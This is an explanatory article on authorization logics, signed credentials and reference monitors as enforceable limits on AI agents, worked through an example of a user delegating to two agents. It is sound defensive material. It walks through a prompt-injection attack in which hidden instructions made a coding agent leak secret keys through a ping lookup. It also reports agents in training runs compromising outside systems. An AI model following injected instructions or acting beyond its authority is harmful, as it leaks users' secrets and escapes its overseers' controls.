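# Authorization logic and proof-carrying authorization as checkable limits on AI agents

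## What does it mean to verify what an agent is permitted to do?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which files, devices and services. An authorization logic is a formal language for writing access control rules. The rules specify who may do what, and on whose authority, precisely enough that a machine can check whether a request follows from them. Computer scientists developed the underlying ideas for shared computers in the 1970s and for computer networks in the 1990s. In the last few years they have applied the same ideas to AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out actions through software tools.

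### Requests, rules and the monitor between them

Before a bank shows a customer a statement online, it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide whether to allow the request (authorization). Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, phrase these as two questions: "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?" For authentication, the bank can combine a password with a check on the customer's network address. Authorization is harder, as Garg (2007) explains in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization*, because someone has to write the bank's rules unambiguously, and then a program has to work out what those rules imply for this customer and this statement.

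The rules are called the policy. A principal is anyone or anything that makes a request, including people, programs, machines, agents and cryptographic keys. Keys are included because people don't communicate with computers directly. A request arrives through a channel, such as a wire, a login session or a signed message, and the computer needs a reason to treat it as coming from a particular person. Lampson and colleagues therefore count the channel itself as a principal and ask whose statements it carries. Authorization logics express this reasoning with an operator written "says".

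The service that holds a resource often has no information about the principal requesting it. Garg gives the example of a digital library that offers free downloads to university students but cannot tell who is a student. The library trusts the university to identify them. The university states that Alice is a student, and Alice relies on that statement when she requests an article. If the university signs the statement, the library can check where it came from. A signed statement that can serve as a premise in the decision is called a credential.

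Enforcing the policy then requires a component that intercepts each request for a resource and allows or blocks it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, called this component a reference monitor and built its recommendations around it. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, so the study assumed an attacker who already had a legitimate account and could run any program. To withstand such an attacker, the monitor had to be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

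Those conditions are demanding, as the study showed by applying them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but that check was suspended whenever the system's supervisor program acted on the user's behalf. If the supervisor is counted as the real monitor, then the monitor contained roughly 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

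Engineers now use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access go through the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, because an intruder can get in through a single unguarded path.

The trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means "relied upon", not necessarily reliable. NIST, the US standards institute, includes hardware, firmware and software in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*. A good design keeps the base small, which Lampson and colleagues do by separating the gathering of evidence from the check that it justifies access. Gathering evidence may involve searching databases and contacting distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can do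 the check. Only the checker, the encryption and the keys need to be trusted. A failure anywhere else may make the system wrongly refuse a request, but won't make it wrongly grant one. This suits AI agents rather well, because the agent making the request doesn't need to be trusted.

### Why an agent is an untrusted requester

A language model produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which are requests to run outside operations such as reading a file or sending an email. Ordinary software around the model carries out each call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A monitor can check each call before the software carries it out.

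The model receives the user's instructions, the contents of a file and a stranger's email as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and nothing reliably marks which tokens are instructions to follow and which are only information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file directed the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a command that tests whether another machine is reachable. To ping a machine by name, a computer must first look the name up, and the attack sent the secrets out inside that lookup. Claude Code required human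 approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it let ping run without approval.

Developers have tried putting delimiters around untrusted text, training models to respect them, and filtering out commands hidden in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, but reports that persistent attackers have kept getting past them and conjectures that they always will. That conjecture is unproven, but a designer hardly needs proof to see the risk. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers a probabilistic monitor that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time. This might be enough against accidents, but an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and a competent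 attacker would do better by learning from the failures.

So designers tend to start from the worst case. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the edge of an agent's isolated environment, treats the model, its tools, its memory and any processes it starts as a single unit that may be fully adversarial and may even mislead the monitor about an action's purpose. It repeats Anderson's three requirements almost word for word, 54 years later. Deployed products are well behind such designs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three deployed command-line agents and found, among other faults, a resumed session that accepted a forged record and a model-based monitor that relied on text the agent controlled as its evidence.

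The same assumption covers harm that occurs without an attacker. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no outsider was directing them. A monitor can block a forbidden request whether it came from an injected command, an ordinary mistake or a goal the model acquired in training.

Even if every agent were honest, it would also be hard to list in advance what an agent needs permission to do. Phone permissions work tolerably well because an app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list what it needs and the user can agree to the list. An agent gets a goal in ordinary language and picks each step after seeing the result of the last. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent may discover a resource or change tools partway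 through, so its plan is often incomplete when someone grants the authority to carry it out. An agent with just ten tools and twenty steps could make 10^20 different sequences of calls, not counting the choice of arguments, which can be any web address or any text.

Nobody can review such a list in advance. A reference monitor makes that review unnecessary, because the policy describes kinds of action and the monitor checks each call against it as the agent makes the call. The agent can do anything the policy permits, so this approach gives no assurance about which permitted actions it will take.

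### Dana, the assistant and Lee

Suppose Dana asks an assistant agent to send the public summary of a project report to Lee, once, and the assistant has a second agent write the summary. Dana has three limits in mind: the summary contains only public content, it goes only to Lee, and it is sent only once.

Dana, both agents, and the mail service are all principals. The work crosses a boundary when somebody reads the report, when the assistant passes material to the second agent, when a draft comes back, and when a message leaves the organization. Zhou and Zhang, who use a very similar example, call for a separate decision at each boundary, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it.

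Dana's limits differ in how hard they are for a monitor to check. The tool call includes the recipient's address, so the monitor can compare it with Lee's. To check that only one message is sent, the monitor has to keep a record of what has already gone out. It also has to handle failures carefully, because if the mail service times out, the message may or may not have been sent, and a retry could produce a second one. The hardest limit to check is that the content is public, because the call contains the text but not its source. The monitor would have to know where the text came from, or someone would have to make sure that the second agent never saw the confidential pages.

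### Four meanings of "verified"

If a vendor tells Dana that this arrangement is "verified", the word could refer to any of four claims, which people often confuse.

The narrowest is that a particular request follows from the policy. Becker, Russo and Sultana, in *Foundations of Logic-Based Trust Management*, fit the definition on one line. The service grants a request Q if and only if

P ∪ C ⊢ Q

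where P is the service's own policy, C is the set of credentials that came with the request, and ⊢ means that Q is derivable from what stands to its left. For Dana, P might contain a rule that an agent may send a text to a recipient if the mailbox owner has authorized that agent for that recipient, the text carries a public label, and the records show the authorization as unused. C holds Dana's signed statement naming the assistant and Lee. If the label and the records are in order, the request to mail Lee is derivable. Put Bob in Lee's place and it isn't, although nobody wrote a rule against Bob. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended exactly this default. When a mechanism grants access only on explicit permission, a mistake in it tends to refuse something legitimate, and people complain. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed.

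A claim that the policy has some stated property, such as "Under this authorization the assistant can mail nobody but Lee", covers every request the assistant could make, with any credentials it could obtain. Formally, for every credential set C and every recipient r other than Lee, the request to mail r is not derivable from P ∪ C. As stated, this is probably false, because Dana could sign a second authorization tomorrow, so C must be limited to sets that contain no new statement from Dana. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read file X, one has to ask whether O'Hara may change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. Becker and colleagues regard evaluating one policy with one set of credentials as easy. Statements meant to hold for all policies are much harder, and they built a theorem prover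 to handle them.

Another claim to verify is that the enforcement software implements the policy. Anderson treated this separately from the security of the design, asking for a proof that the model was secure and a demonstration that the running system corresponded to the model. Attempts to break in could not replace either one. Every attempt Anderson knew of had succeeded, and a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

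Zhou and Zhang show how the correspondence between policy and controls can fail without any component malfunctioning. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records the content and the recipient. The system then issues the agent a credential that amounts to "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine, and would also deliver to Bob. This breaks the condition that every effect the controls allow, once translated back into the policy's terms, must be an effect the policy allows. Software that is stricter than its policy still meets the condition, though it blocks some useful work.

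Dana presumably cares most that the agent does what its user wanted. Even if the request was derivable, the policy has the property claimed for it, and the software is faithful, the assistant could send Lee one message, made up entirely of public text, that describes the project as on schedule when the report's public pages list it as six months late. This would break no rule. The second agent might have misread a table, or someone might have planted an instruction in the report. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that controls what agents can reach, explicitly does not claim to prevent untrusted text from changing a model's plan or to prevent a trusted recipient from forwarding data after delivery.

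The policy can also be wrong. In the ping attack, the rules themselves let the command run without approval. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a user who has to translate protection needs into a very different specification language "will make errors", and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists checking a policy against its user's intentions as an open research problem. A wrong policy can also block legitimate actions. If Lee has changed address, a monitor that enforces the policy correctly may block the message Dana asked for.

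Authorization methods check whether a request follows from the policy, what properties the policy has, and whether the software enforces it. They don't establish that the agent did what its user wanted. Dana wants Lee to receive a good summary, without anything leaking or breaking along the way. Rules about permitted actions mainly help prevent the leaks and breakage. The central question about using these rules on AI agents is how much of what Dana wants they can ensure.

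## How does a logic express who said what and who may act for whom?

Suppose Dana asks the assistant for a summary of the project report, and the assistant passes the job to the second agent. The second agent then asks the file store to open the report, but the store has never dealt with this agent before. To decide, the store has to distinguish what Dana stated, what the assistant stated, and what the assistant only reported Dana as stating. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, introduced a notation for this, first at a conference in 1991 and then at full length in 1993. Later authorization logics kept most of the notation but differ in which rules of reasoning they use with it, and those differences affect security.

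### Saying, controlling and speaking for

The basic formula is "A says s", where A is a principal and s is a statement. The statement can be a command ("delete the file") or a claim ("this key belongs to Lee"). "Says" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary English. Lampson and colleagues read the formula as making A responsible for s, since A may be absent and may never have seen s. For instance, every principal counts as saying every theorem of the logic. If A says s and says that s implies t, then A also says t, even if A never drew that conclusion.

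Saying something doesn't make it true. Trust enters through "A controls s", which abbreviates

(A says s) → s

where → means "implies". An access control list for a file is then a list of principals who control the statement "this file may be opened". Trust of this kind is specific, so the store can accept Dana's word about the report and ignore it about the payroll.

"A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too:

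(A speaks for B) → ((A says s) → (B says s))

A principal is at least as powerful as any principal it speaks for. Dana's cryptographic key speaks for Dana, and each member of a team speaks for the team. If the team controls a statement, so does every member, so the store's list needs to include only the team.

### Principals built from other principals

Some requests come from more than one principal. The joint principal "A ∧ B" says whatever A and B both say, which is useful when a rule requires two signatures. It is also used to define "speaks for". A speaks for B when A ∧ B is the same principal as A, meaning that B's signature adds nothing to A's.

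"The assistant quoting Dana says s" means that the assistant says that Dana says s. The assistant could be mistaken or lying, so Dana may not have said s.

Principals can also reduce their own power by adopting a role. Dana might act as "Dana as Reader", a principal that the store allows only to open files. Dana speaks for Dana as Reader, but the reverse doesn't hold, so a program that holds only the weaker identity cannot use it to gain Dana's full authority. Abadi and colleagues intended roles for running untrusted software and for system administrators who want protection from their own mistakes.

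The form "B for A" expresses delegation. A statement from "the assistant quoting Dana" is evidence that the assistant made it, but not that Dana authorized the assistant to do so. "The assistant for Dana" requires both the quotation and a delegation from Dana. Lampson and colleagues also require the assistant to accept the delegation, on the grounds that both parties contribute to what the compound principal says. Abadi and colleagues define "B for A" as (B ∧ D) quoting A, where D is an imaginary delegation server that backs up B's quotations of A once A has delegated to B. Nobody needs to build D, and they think leaving it imaginary is perhaps better, since an attacker could break into a real server.

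If the assistant simply spoke for Dana, the store would conclude "Dana says: open the report" and could decide only on Dana's rights. The compound name also identifies the assistant, so a server can grant it less or more than it would grant Dana alone. In one of their examples, a file server refuses to let a known malicious workstation read a user's files, even though the user has logged in there. In another, a server lets a trusted machine read a program that the user may run but not read, because the machine will run it without displaying it. Dana's mail service could likewise let Dana write to anybody but let the assistant for Dana write only to Lee. A store could also let a vetted summarizing agent for Dana open raw survey answers that Dana may see only in summary.

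When delegations are chained, the placement of the brackets matters. "The second agent for (the assistant for Dana)" is a stronger principal than "(the second agent for the assistant) for Dana". Under the weaker name, the second agent need not have checked that Dana delegated to the assistant, or even that Dana exists.

### The axioms of ICL, and handoff

In *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, Garg and Abadi study a small logic called ICL that drops the compound principals and focuses on "says". ICL adds three axioms to intuitionistic logic. Intuitionistic logic is stricter than ordinary (classical) logic and requires a proof of "s or t" to contain a proof of s or a proof of t.

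- **Unit:** s → (A says s). Every principal supports every true statement.
- **Closure under consequence:** (A says (s → t)) → ((A says s) → (A says t)). A principal who states a rule and its condition also states its conclusion.
- **Idempotence:** (A says (A says s)) → (A says s). Saying that one says something amounts to saying it.

An extension of ICL adds "speaks for", with the meaning given above, and one more axiom:

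- **Handoff:** (B says (A speaks for B)) → (A speaks for B). Every principal decides who speaks on its behalf.

Under unit, Dana says every true statement, including those Dana has never heard of. That would be wrong in a logic of knowledge, but Garg and Pfenning argue in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic* that "says" shouldn't be read as knowledge or belief. On their reading, it records what a principal is prepared to affirm, and everyone is prepared to affirm what is true. (The converse fails, because principals can affirm falsehoods.) Unit also lets the store apply its own rules about Dana to what Dana says. If Dana says s, then it is true that Dana says s, so the store says that Dana says s.

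Lampson and colleagues justify handoff by arguing that the assistant gains little from it, since the assistant could otherwise ask Dana to repeat each statement, with the same effect as long as Dana is competent and reachable. This is a good argument for a key, which only carries Dana's statements, but it seems weaker for an agent that composes its own, because Dana would refuse to repeat some of them if asked each time.

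The three ICL axioms imply handoff, without a separate axiom for it, if "A speaks for B" is defined as "for every statement X, if A says X then B says X". Suppose B says that A speaks for B, and A says some X. By unit, B says that A says X. B also says that if A says X then B says X, so by closure B says that B says X. By idempotence, B says X. This holds for any X, so A speaks for B.

### May the second agent read the report?

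Let "read" stand for "the second agent may read the report", where the report is the file that holds its public pages. The derivation follows the pattern of an example by Garg and Abadi about deleting a file. It starts from four premises:

1. (Store says read) → read. The monitor obeys the store about the store's own files.
2. Store says ((Dana says read) → read). The store trusts Dana on this question.
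3. Dana says (Assistant speaks for Dana). Dana signed this when setting up the assistant.
4. Assistant says read. The assistant signed this when passing on the job.

The rest is mechanical:

5. Assistant speaks for Dana, from 3 by handoff.
6. Dana says read, from 4 and 5 by the meaning of "speaks for".
7. Store says (Dana says read), from 6 by unit.
8. Store says read, from 2 and 7 by closure under consequence.
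9. read, from 1 and 8.

Take away premise 3 and the derivation stops at once, because the assistant's statement then has no connection to anyone the store trusts.

The proposition names the second agent because if it were only "the report may be read", a proof obtained for one reader would work for every other reader too. Genovese and Garg point out this problem in *New Modalities for Access Control Logics* and fix it with a separate permission operator that carries the reader's name. They mention that putting the name into the proposition, as here, also works.

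Premise 3 is much broader than the job requires. If the store also trusts Dana about who may read the payroll file, then the assistant can sign "Bob may read the payroll file" and lines 5 to 9 follow as before.

### How one false statement can commit a principal to everything

Neither the word "says" nor its standard mathematical model determines which axioms are right. The model gives each principal a set of worlds at each possible world, and A says s if s holds in all of them. Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* describes this as formally viable but not very informative about authority. Designers therefore judge an axiom largely by its consequences, and unit has a bad one in classical logic.

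- If s is true, then "s, or A says false" holds already.
- If s is false, then unit gives A says (not s), and closure combines this with A says s to give A says false.

Classical logic guarantees that one of these cases holds, so it proves

(A says s) → (s or (A says false))

"False" here is the statement that is never true, and it implies every statement t. By unit, A says (false → t). If A also says false, then by closure A says t, so A is committed to every statement.

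Suppose the assistant tells someone that the report has forty pages when it has thirty-eight. Since the assistant speaks for Dana, Dana has said it too, and has therefore also said that Bob may read the payroll file. The store trusts Dana about the payroll, so Bob may read it, even though nobody forged a signature or stole a key. An assistant built on a language model will eventually get a page count wrong.

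In 2008, Abadi compared the advantages and disadvantages of the possible axioms for "says". *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023) recounts one result, that in classical logic unit implies the formula above, called "Escalation". Unit is useful in ICL but dangerous in classical logic, so an axiom can't be assessed apart from the logic it's used in.

### Changing the logic

ICL avoids Escalation because it is intuitionistic. An intuitionistic proof of "s, or A says false" would have to show which of the two holds, and Garg and Pfenning observe that a proof that A says s gives no general way of showing either. According to *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic*, Garg also argues for intuitionistic logic on security grounds: when a monitor grants access, it should be possible to see where the authority came from. A proof by cases doesn't show that if it leaves open which case holds.

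This protection fails if the policy can prove that s is false, because the second case of the argument then works in ICL too. For example, a policy that records the report's true length, and treats two different lengths as a contradiction, would prove the assistant wrong about the forty pages and so make the assistant say everything. Garg and Pfenning advise keeping "false", and therefore negation, out of policies altogether, but for a different reason. To establish that something is not the case, a monitor may have to check every fact in the system, including facts on distant machines, and if it misses one it may grant access by mistake. Their advice also keeps the assistant from being made to say everything in this way, since a policy that can't conclude "false" can't prove any statement false.

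Another response is to weaken the axioms. In the 1993 calculus, every principal says every theorem of the logic, but not necessarily every true statement. "The report does not have forty pages" is true but isn't a theorem, so we can't infer that the assistant says it, and Escalation doesn't follow even though the logic is classical.

Abadi and colleagues also refused to adopt handoff as a general axiom, because it would let any member of a group authorize anyone else to speak for the group. For example, Lee is a member of the project team, so Lee speaks for the team. If Lee says that Bob speaks for the team, then the team says so too, and by handoff Bob does speak for the team. In their calculus, the policy writer instead states "Dana controls (the assistant speaks for Dana)" where that is reasonable, and leaves out the equivalent for the team. This takes more writing, but it requires someone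 to consider each case.

They also rejected idempotence, partly because it complicates decisions. With it, a joint request from A and B would succeed if the server trusted either "A quoting B" or "B quoting A", so the server would have to check both. *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (2013) supports axioms of this kind but calls it debatable whether authorization logics need them.

Abadi later returned to unit and handoff through the Dependency Core Calculus (DCC), which was originally a way to track which results of a program depend on which inputs. When DCC is read as an intuitionistic logic, unit and handoff are theorems, in Abadi's words "apparently without annoying consequences". *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) notes that DCC can prove that A speaks for B only if a fixed ordering of principals already supports it. This restriction is awkward for an assistant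 that picks its helper halfway through a job. The 2021 calculus lets a running program add delegations, and it checks the flow of information each time because the circumstances of a delegation can reveal a secret.

### Delegating one statement at a time

Garg and Pfenning left general delegation out of their logic, although they had a way to add it. They regard it as a security risk, because it covers every kind of statement, including kinds the delegating principal doesn't know exist. Dana can delegate just the statement at issue by replacing premise 3 with

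Dana says ((Assistant says read) → read)

The assistant says "read", so by unit Dana says that the assistant says it, and by closure Dana says "read". This is line 6 again, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. What the assistant says about the payroll file now has no effect on Dana. Even under classical logic, where the wrong page count would make the assistant say everything, that error would commit Dana only to "read".

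Lampson and colleagues suggest two other ways to get a similar result. One is to restrict the speaks-for relation, as in "speaks for reads". The other is to have the assistant speak for Dana as Reader, which works if the store's lists give that role few enough permissions. Genovese and Garg introduce a control operator that its holder can pass on in part, so a principal who controls the deletion of two files can give someone else control over deleting one of them. The rewritten premise seems to fit Dana's case best, since it adds nothing to the logic and anyone can see from it what Dana granted.

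Dana's delegation doesn't restrict the grounds on which the assistant says "read". Genovese and Garg's logic replaces unit with a weaker axiom, that if A says s then B says that A says s. This is enough for line 7, and it doesn't make principals affirm arbitrary truths. Yet they show that even the weaker axiom can let one principal's bad reasoning affect what another principal says. Suppose Dana expects the assistant to approve readers only for good reasons, but the assistant has adopted the rule "any agent that the report's text recommends may read it". If the assistant also says that the text recommends the second agent, it follows that the assistant says "read", and therefore that Dana says it too. Dana's delegation cannot exclude that rule.

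Their remedy is another operator, "ratified", for statements that a principal has made and the listener has chosen to trust. In their example, a hospital's records administrator lets doctors see patient files and relies on the personnel department to say who is a doctor. The department has a rule that every administrator is a doctor and, by mistake, another rule that every employee is a doctor. The records administrator ratifies only the rule about administrators. Alice therefore gets access if the department lists her as an administrator, but not if it lists her only as an employee. The drawback is that somebody must decide which of the department's rules to ratify, and must spot the bad one.

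### Proving that a principal has no influence

When several principals issue statements, Dana may want to know which of them could affect a decision. Non-interference theorems show that one principal's statements can't change what follows about another unless the policy links the two. In Garg and Pfenning's logic, the reason is a single inference rule, which lets one assume s from "K says s" only while proving something else that K affirms. Conclusions drawn from K's statements therefore count only as things K affirms, unless the policy gives them wider effect. This holds even if K says "false". Without this restriction, one principal's contradiction would give every principal access to every resource.

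Their simplest theorem concerns outsiders. Let Γ be a policy and γ a conclusion, and suppose that neither mentions K and that no rule in the policy applies to all principals at once. Then for every statement s,

Γ together with (K says s) proves γ if and only if Γ alone proves γ.

A stranger can sign as many statements about the project report as they like, and the store's decision will be the same.

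Principals whom the policy does mention need a finer analysis. Garg and Pfenning go through the rules and list which kinds of statement, by which principal, could contribute to which others. If no path leads from one statement to another, the first cannot influence the second. They try this on four hospitals. Hospital A lets physicians read their patients' records. It accepts any hospital's statement about who is a patient's physician, but not another hospital's statement about who may read a record. The analysis confirms that if hospital B says "Alice may read Peter's record", this makes no difference at hospital A. But if hospital B says "Alice is Peter's physician", Alice can read the record, which an administrator who looked only at the rule about reading records might well miss.

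The same analysis shows that under Dana's limited delegation, no statement by the assistant can make Dana say that Bob may read the payroll file. A program can carry out the analysis, but the analysis tracks only kinds of statement and ignores whom they are about. If Dana trusts the assistant's word on sending mail to Lee, the analysis finds that what the assistant says about mail may affect what Dana says about mail. It therefore can't rule out an effect on mail to Bob, even if the policy allows none.

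These theorems cover what follows from signed statements, not what led a principal to sign them. The stranger whose own signature has no effect can still use prompt injection to get the assistant to sign "the second agent may read the report". The store then receives an ordinary statement by the assistant, and the resulting proof is valid even though it doesn't mention the stranger.

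## How do signed credentials pass authority from a person to an agent?

The proof that let the second agent read the report used signed statements from Dana and the assistant. For the proof to work, the store had to interpret those statements and combine them with its own rules, although it had never dealt with the second agent. Early internet services each handled this in their own way, if at all. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) treated it as a single problem common to all of them and called it trust management. This problem includes writing policies and credentials, checking whether a set of credentials satisfies a policy, and leaving some judgements to third parties.

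### From names to permissions

Certificates in the 1990s, such as X.509 certificates, which secure websites still use, and those in the PGP system for encrypted email, mostly tied a cryptographic key to a name. But a name helps only if the service already has a rule about it, and the store has no rule about the second agent. In the mailing-list post *"trust management" vs. "certified identity"*, Blaze (1996) proposed dropping certified identity and asking what one trusts each key to do. Dana could then sign a credential stating that a certain key may send mail to Lee, without establishing who or what holds the key.

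Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy built the PolicyMaker system on this idea. A service gave it a request, the service's own policy and some credentials, and PolicyMaker reported whether the request complied with the policy. Policies and credentials were small programs, which made them very flexible. PolicyMaker's successor, KeyNote, used one simple language for both, so that a credential written for one service could be processed by another.

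KeyNote credentials pass a permission along a chain of keys. In *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework*, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2002) illustrate a limitation of this approach with a bookstore that wants to give students at a nearby university a 15% discount. The bookstore can't write "any student gets the discount" in KeyNote. It can pass the discount to the university's key, but then the university has to sign a separate credential for every student and every business that offers a discount. Or the university can create a key that stands for all its students, but then every business has to find out which key that is.

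SPKI/SDSI, a merger of two designs, solves part of this. SPKI certificates pass on permissions much as KeyNote's do. SDSI added local names, so the university defines "the university's students" by signing certificates, and nobody needs a worldwide directory of groups. Names can also be linked, as in "Dana's assistant's helper". Names can't carry details such as a year of study or a credit limit.

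Li and colleagues designed the RT languages, which build on local names and add those details. A role such as University.student is a set of principals, and only the university can define it. The bookstore writes one rule that includes University.student in its own discount role, so a student can get the discount by showing an ordinary student ID. The bookstore can also serve students of universities it doesn't know, by accepting IDs from any university that an accrediting board lists.

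Microsoft's SecPAL, a few years later, made such rules readable to people who aren't logicians. Its statements read almost like English and use the phrase "can say" for delegation. The store might state that Dana can say who can read the report. It might also attach a condition, such as an end date, and specify whether Dana may pass this power on.

### The project report in Datalog

In RT, a service's policy takes the same form as the credentials it receives. Suppose the organization's IT department vets agents, and the store wants readers of the report to be both vetted and named by someone acting for an owner. Writing Agent2 for the second agent, six statements are enough:

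1. Store.reader ← Store.delegate ∩ IT.vetted
2. Store.delegate ← Store.owner.helper
3. Store.owner ← Dana
4. Dana.helper ← Assistant.helper
5. Assistant.helper ← Agent2
6. IT.vetted ← Agent2

The role on the left of the arrow includes whatever is on the right. Statement 1 therefore makes a principal a reader if it is both a delegate and vetted. Under statement 2, anyone an owner names as a helper is a delegate. In statement 4, Dana accepts as helpers anyone the assistant names. Statements 1 to 3 are the store's policy. Dana, the assistant and the IT department each sign one of the other three.

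Li and colleagues define the meaning of such statements by translating them into Datalog, a rule language from database research. In the translation below, "member(Store, reader, z)" means that z belongs to the store's reader role. The symbol ":-" means "if", and x and z stand for any principal.

```
member(Store, reader, z)   :- member(Store, delegate, z), member(IT, vetted, z)
member(Store, delegate, z) :- member(Store, owner, x), member(x, helper, z)
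member(Store, owner, Dana)
member(Dana, helper, z)    :- member(Assistant, helper, z)
member(Assistant, helper, Agent2)
member(IT, vetted, Agent2)
```

To find out what follows, a program starts with the three plain facts and applies every rule to everything established so far. It repeats this until a round produces nothing new.

| Round | New fact | Rule used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Dana is an owner; Agent2 is the assistant's helper; Agent2 is vetted | 3, 5, 6 |
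| 1 | Agent2 is Dana's helper | 4 |
| 2 | Agent2 is a delegate | 2, with Dana as x |
| 3 | Agent2 is a reader | 1 |
| 4 | None, so the program stops | |

The second agent may read the report. The program always stops, because any variable to the left of ":-" must also appear on the right, so the rules can't introduce new names.

The assistant can't read the report, because Dana gave it the power to name helpers but didn't make it one. It could become a delegate by signing "Assistant.helper ← Assistant", but it would still need the IT department's credential to become a reader. It could also sign "Assistant.helper ← Agent2.helper", which would let the second agent bring in a third. Dana would have to trust the assistant not to do that.

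RT^D, another part of the RT family, suits agents better. It lets Dana delegate the capacity to act in a role. The holder can use that capacity and pass it on, but can't use it to define roles or change who belongs to them. Li and colleagues had in mind a user who starts a session, which starts a second process, which starts a third on another machine, where each must be able to act for the user. The access decision doesn't depend on whom the request is made for, but the derivation identifies that person, and the service can log it for auditors.

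RT can also require two different principals to cooperate. In one example, a manager may submit or approve purchase orders but can't approve their own. An organization could likewise require one agent to write a summary and another to approve it. But the rule only requires different keys, so two copies of the same language model with separate keys would satisfy it, and they may well make the same mistakes.

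Since credentials can be rules as well as facts, a requester can use them to extract secrets, in what Becker and colleagues call a probing attack. Suppose a service lets anyone register after signing a statement of consent, and Alice wants to know whether Bob is registered. She signs two rules: "Alice consents if Alice says that Bob is registered" and "Alice says that Bob is registered if the service says so." She submits them and asks for permission to register. Unless Alice has consented in some other way, the service answers yes exactly when Bob is registered. Becker and colleagues report that simple filtering of credentials generally can't prevent this without crippling the policy.

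### Handing on less than one holds

Dana could also give the assistant a token to present with its requests, and the assistant could pass a copy to the second agent. Ideally, each would narrow the token's authority before passing it on, a practice called attenuation.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, allow this without any contact with the issuer. They use a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a short value computed from a secret key and a text. Nobody without the key can compute it. Suppose the mail service has a secret key k and issues a token for Dana's mailbox. Dana adds the restriction "only to Lee", and the assistant adds "before noon":

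s₀ = MAC(k, token identifier)

s₁ = MAC(s₀, "only to Lee")

s₂ = MAC(s₁, "before noon")

The token now contains the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. Whoever holds it can add another restriction, using s₂ as the key for the next step. To remove "before noon", the holder would need s₁, which they have no practical way to compute from s₂. The mail service starts from k, repeats the steps and compares the result with the value in the token.

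But the mail service needs k to check a token, and anyone with k can also make tokens. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that this makes every verifier a potential forger, which matters when agents from several companies work together. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so any service can check a token with the issuer's public key but can't use that key to create one.

Biscuit states restrictions in Datalog, with an addition. An ordinary Datalog rule can only add conclusions, so appending one to a token could never narrow it. Biscuit therefore includes checks, and a request must pass all of them. If the checks in block i of the token allow the set of requests Sᵢ, then the whole token allows at most

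S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

and appending a block can't enlarge this set. Prakash's own design builds on Biscuit. In one example, a person's system signs a first block that allows searching and email, with a budget of 500 cents and a 30-minute limit. An orchestrating agent, which divides up the work, adds a block that leaves a specialist agent only searching and 100 cents. *InterSAGE* (2026) gets the same narrowing by intersecting signed sets of capabilities directly, so the verifier needs no Datalog engine.

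A program can easily check that "search" is narrower than "search and email", but it's harder to tell whether "the public summary" is narrower than "material about the project". Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, observe that attenuation needs an agreed ordering of scopes and each field has to supply its own.

Dana's limit of one message is hard to enforce because the assistant could give copies of the token to two agents, and each copy would look unused. Prakash's budgets have the same weakness, since each one caps a single token and the verifier doesn't add up what several agents have spent. Someone has to track the total use across agents. In *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a credential for one exact payment, which the payment system uses up at the moment it pays. A mail service could do the same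 with Dana's message, but it would have to remember which credentials it had already accepted.

### Taking authority back

If Dana withdraws statement 4 and the store reruns the Datalog program without it, round 1 yields nothing and the second agent can't read the report. But getting the store to leave statement 4 out is difficult, because the second agent can still present the signed copy and its signature is still valid. The agent has no reason to present the withdrawal too.

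The store would need to establish that Dana has not withdrawn the credential. Li and colleagues kept negative conditions like this out of RT because the service would need complete information to check them, which is much the same reason Garg and Pfenning gave. If the service misses a revocation notice, it grants access by mistake.

Expiry avoids the problem because the store can check on its own clock that it isn't yet noon, instead of having to confirm that nobody has withdrawn the credential. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour to any system for revoking them. However, a stolen token still works until it expires, and shorter lifetimes mean somebody has to issue new tokens more often, which is awkward if Dana has gone home while the agents work.

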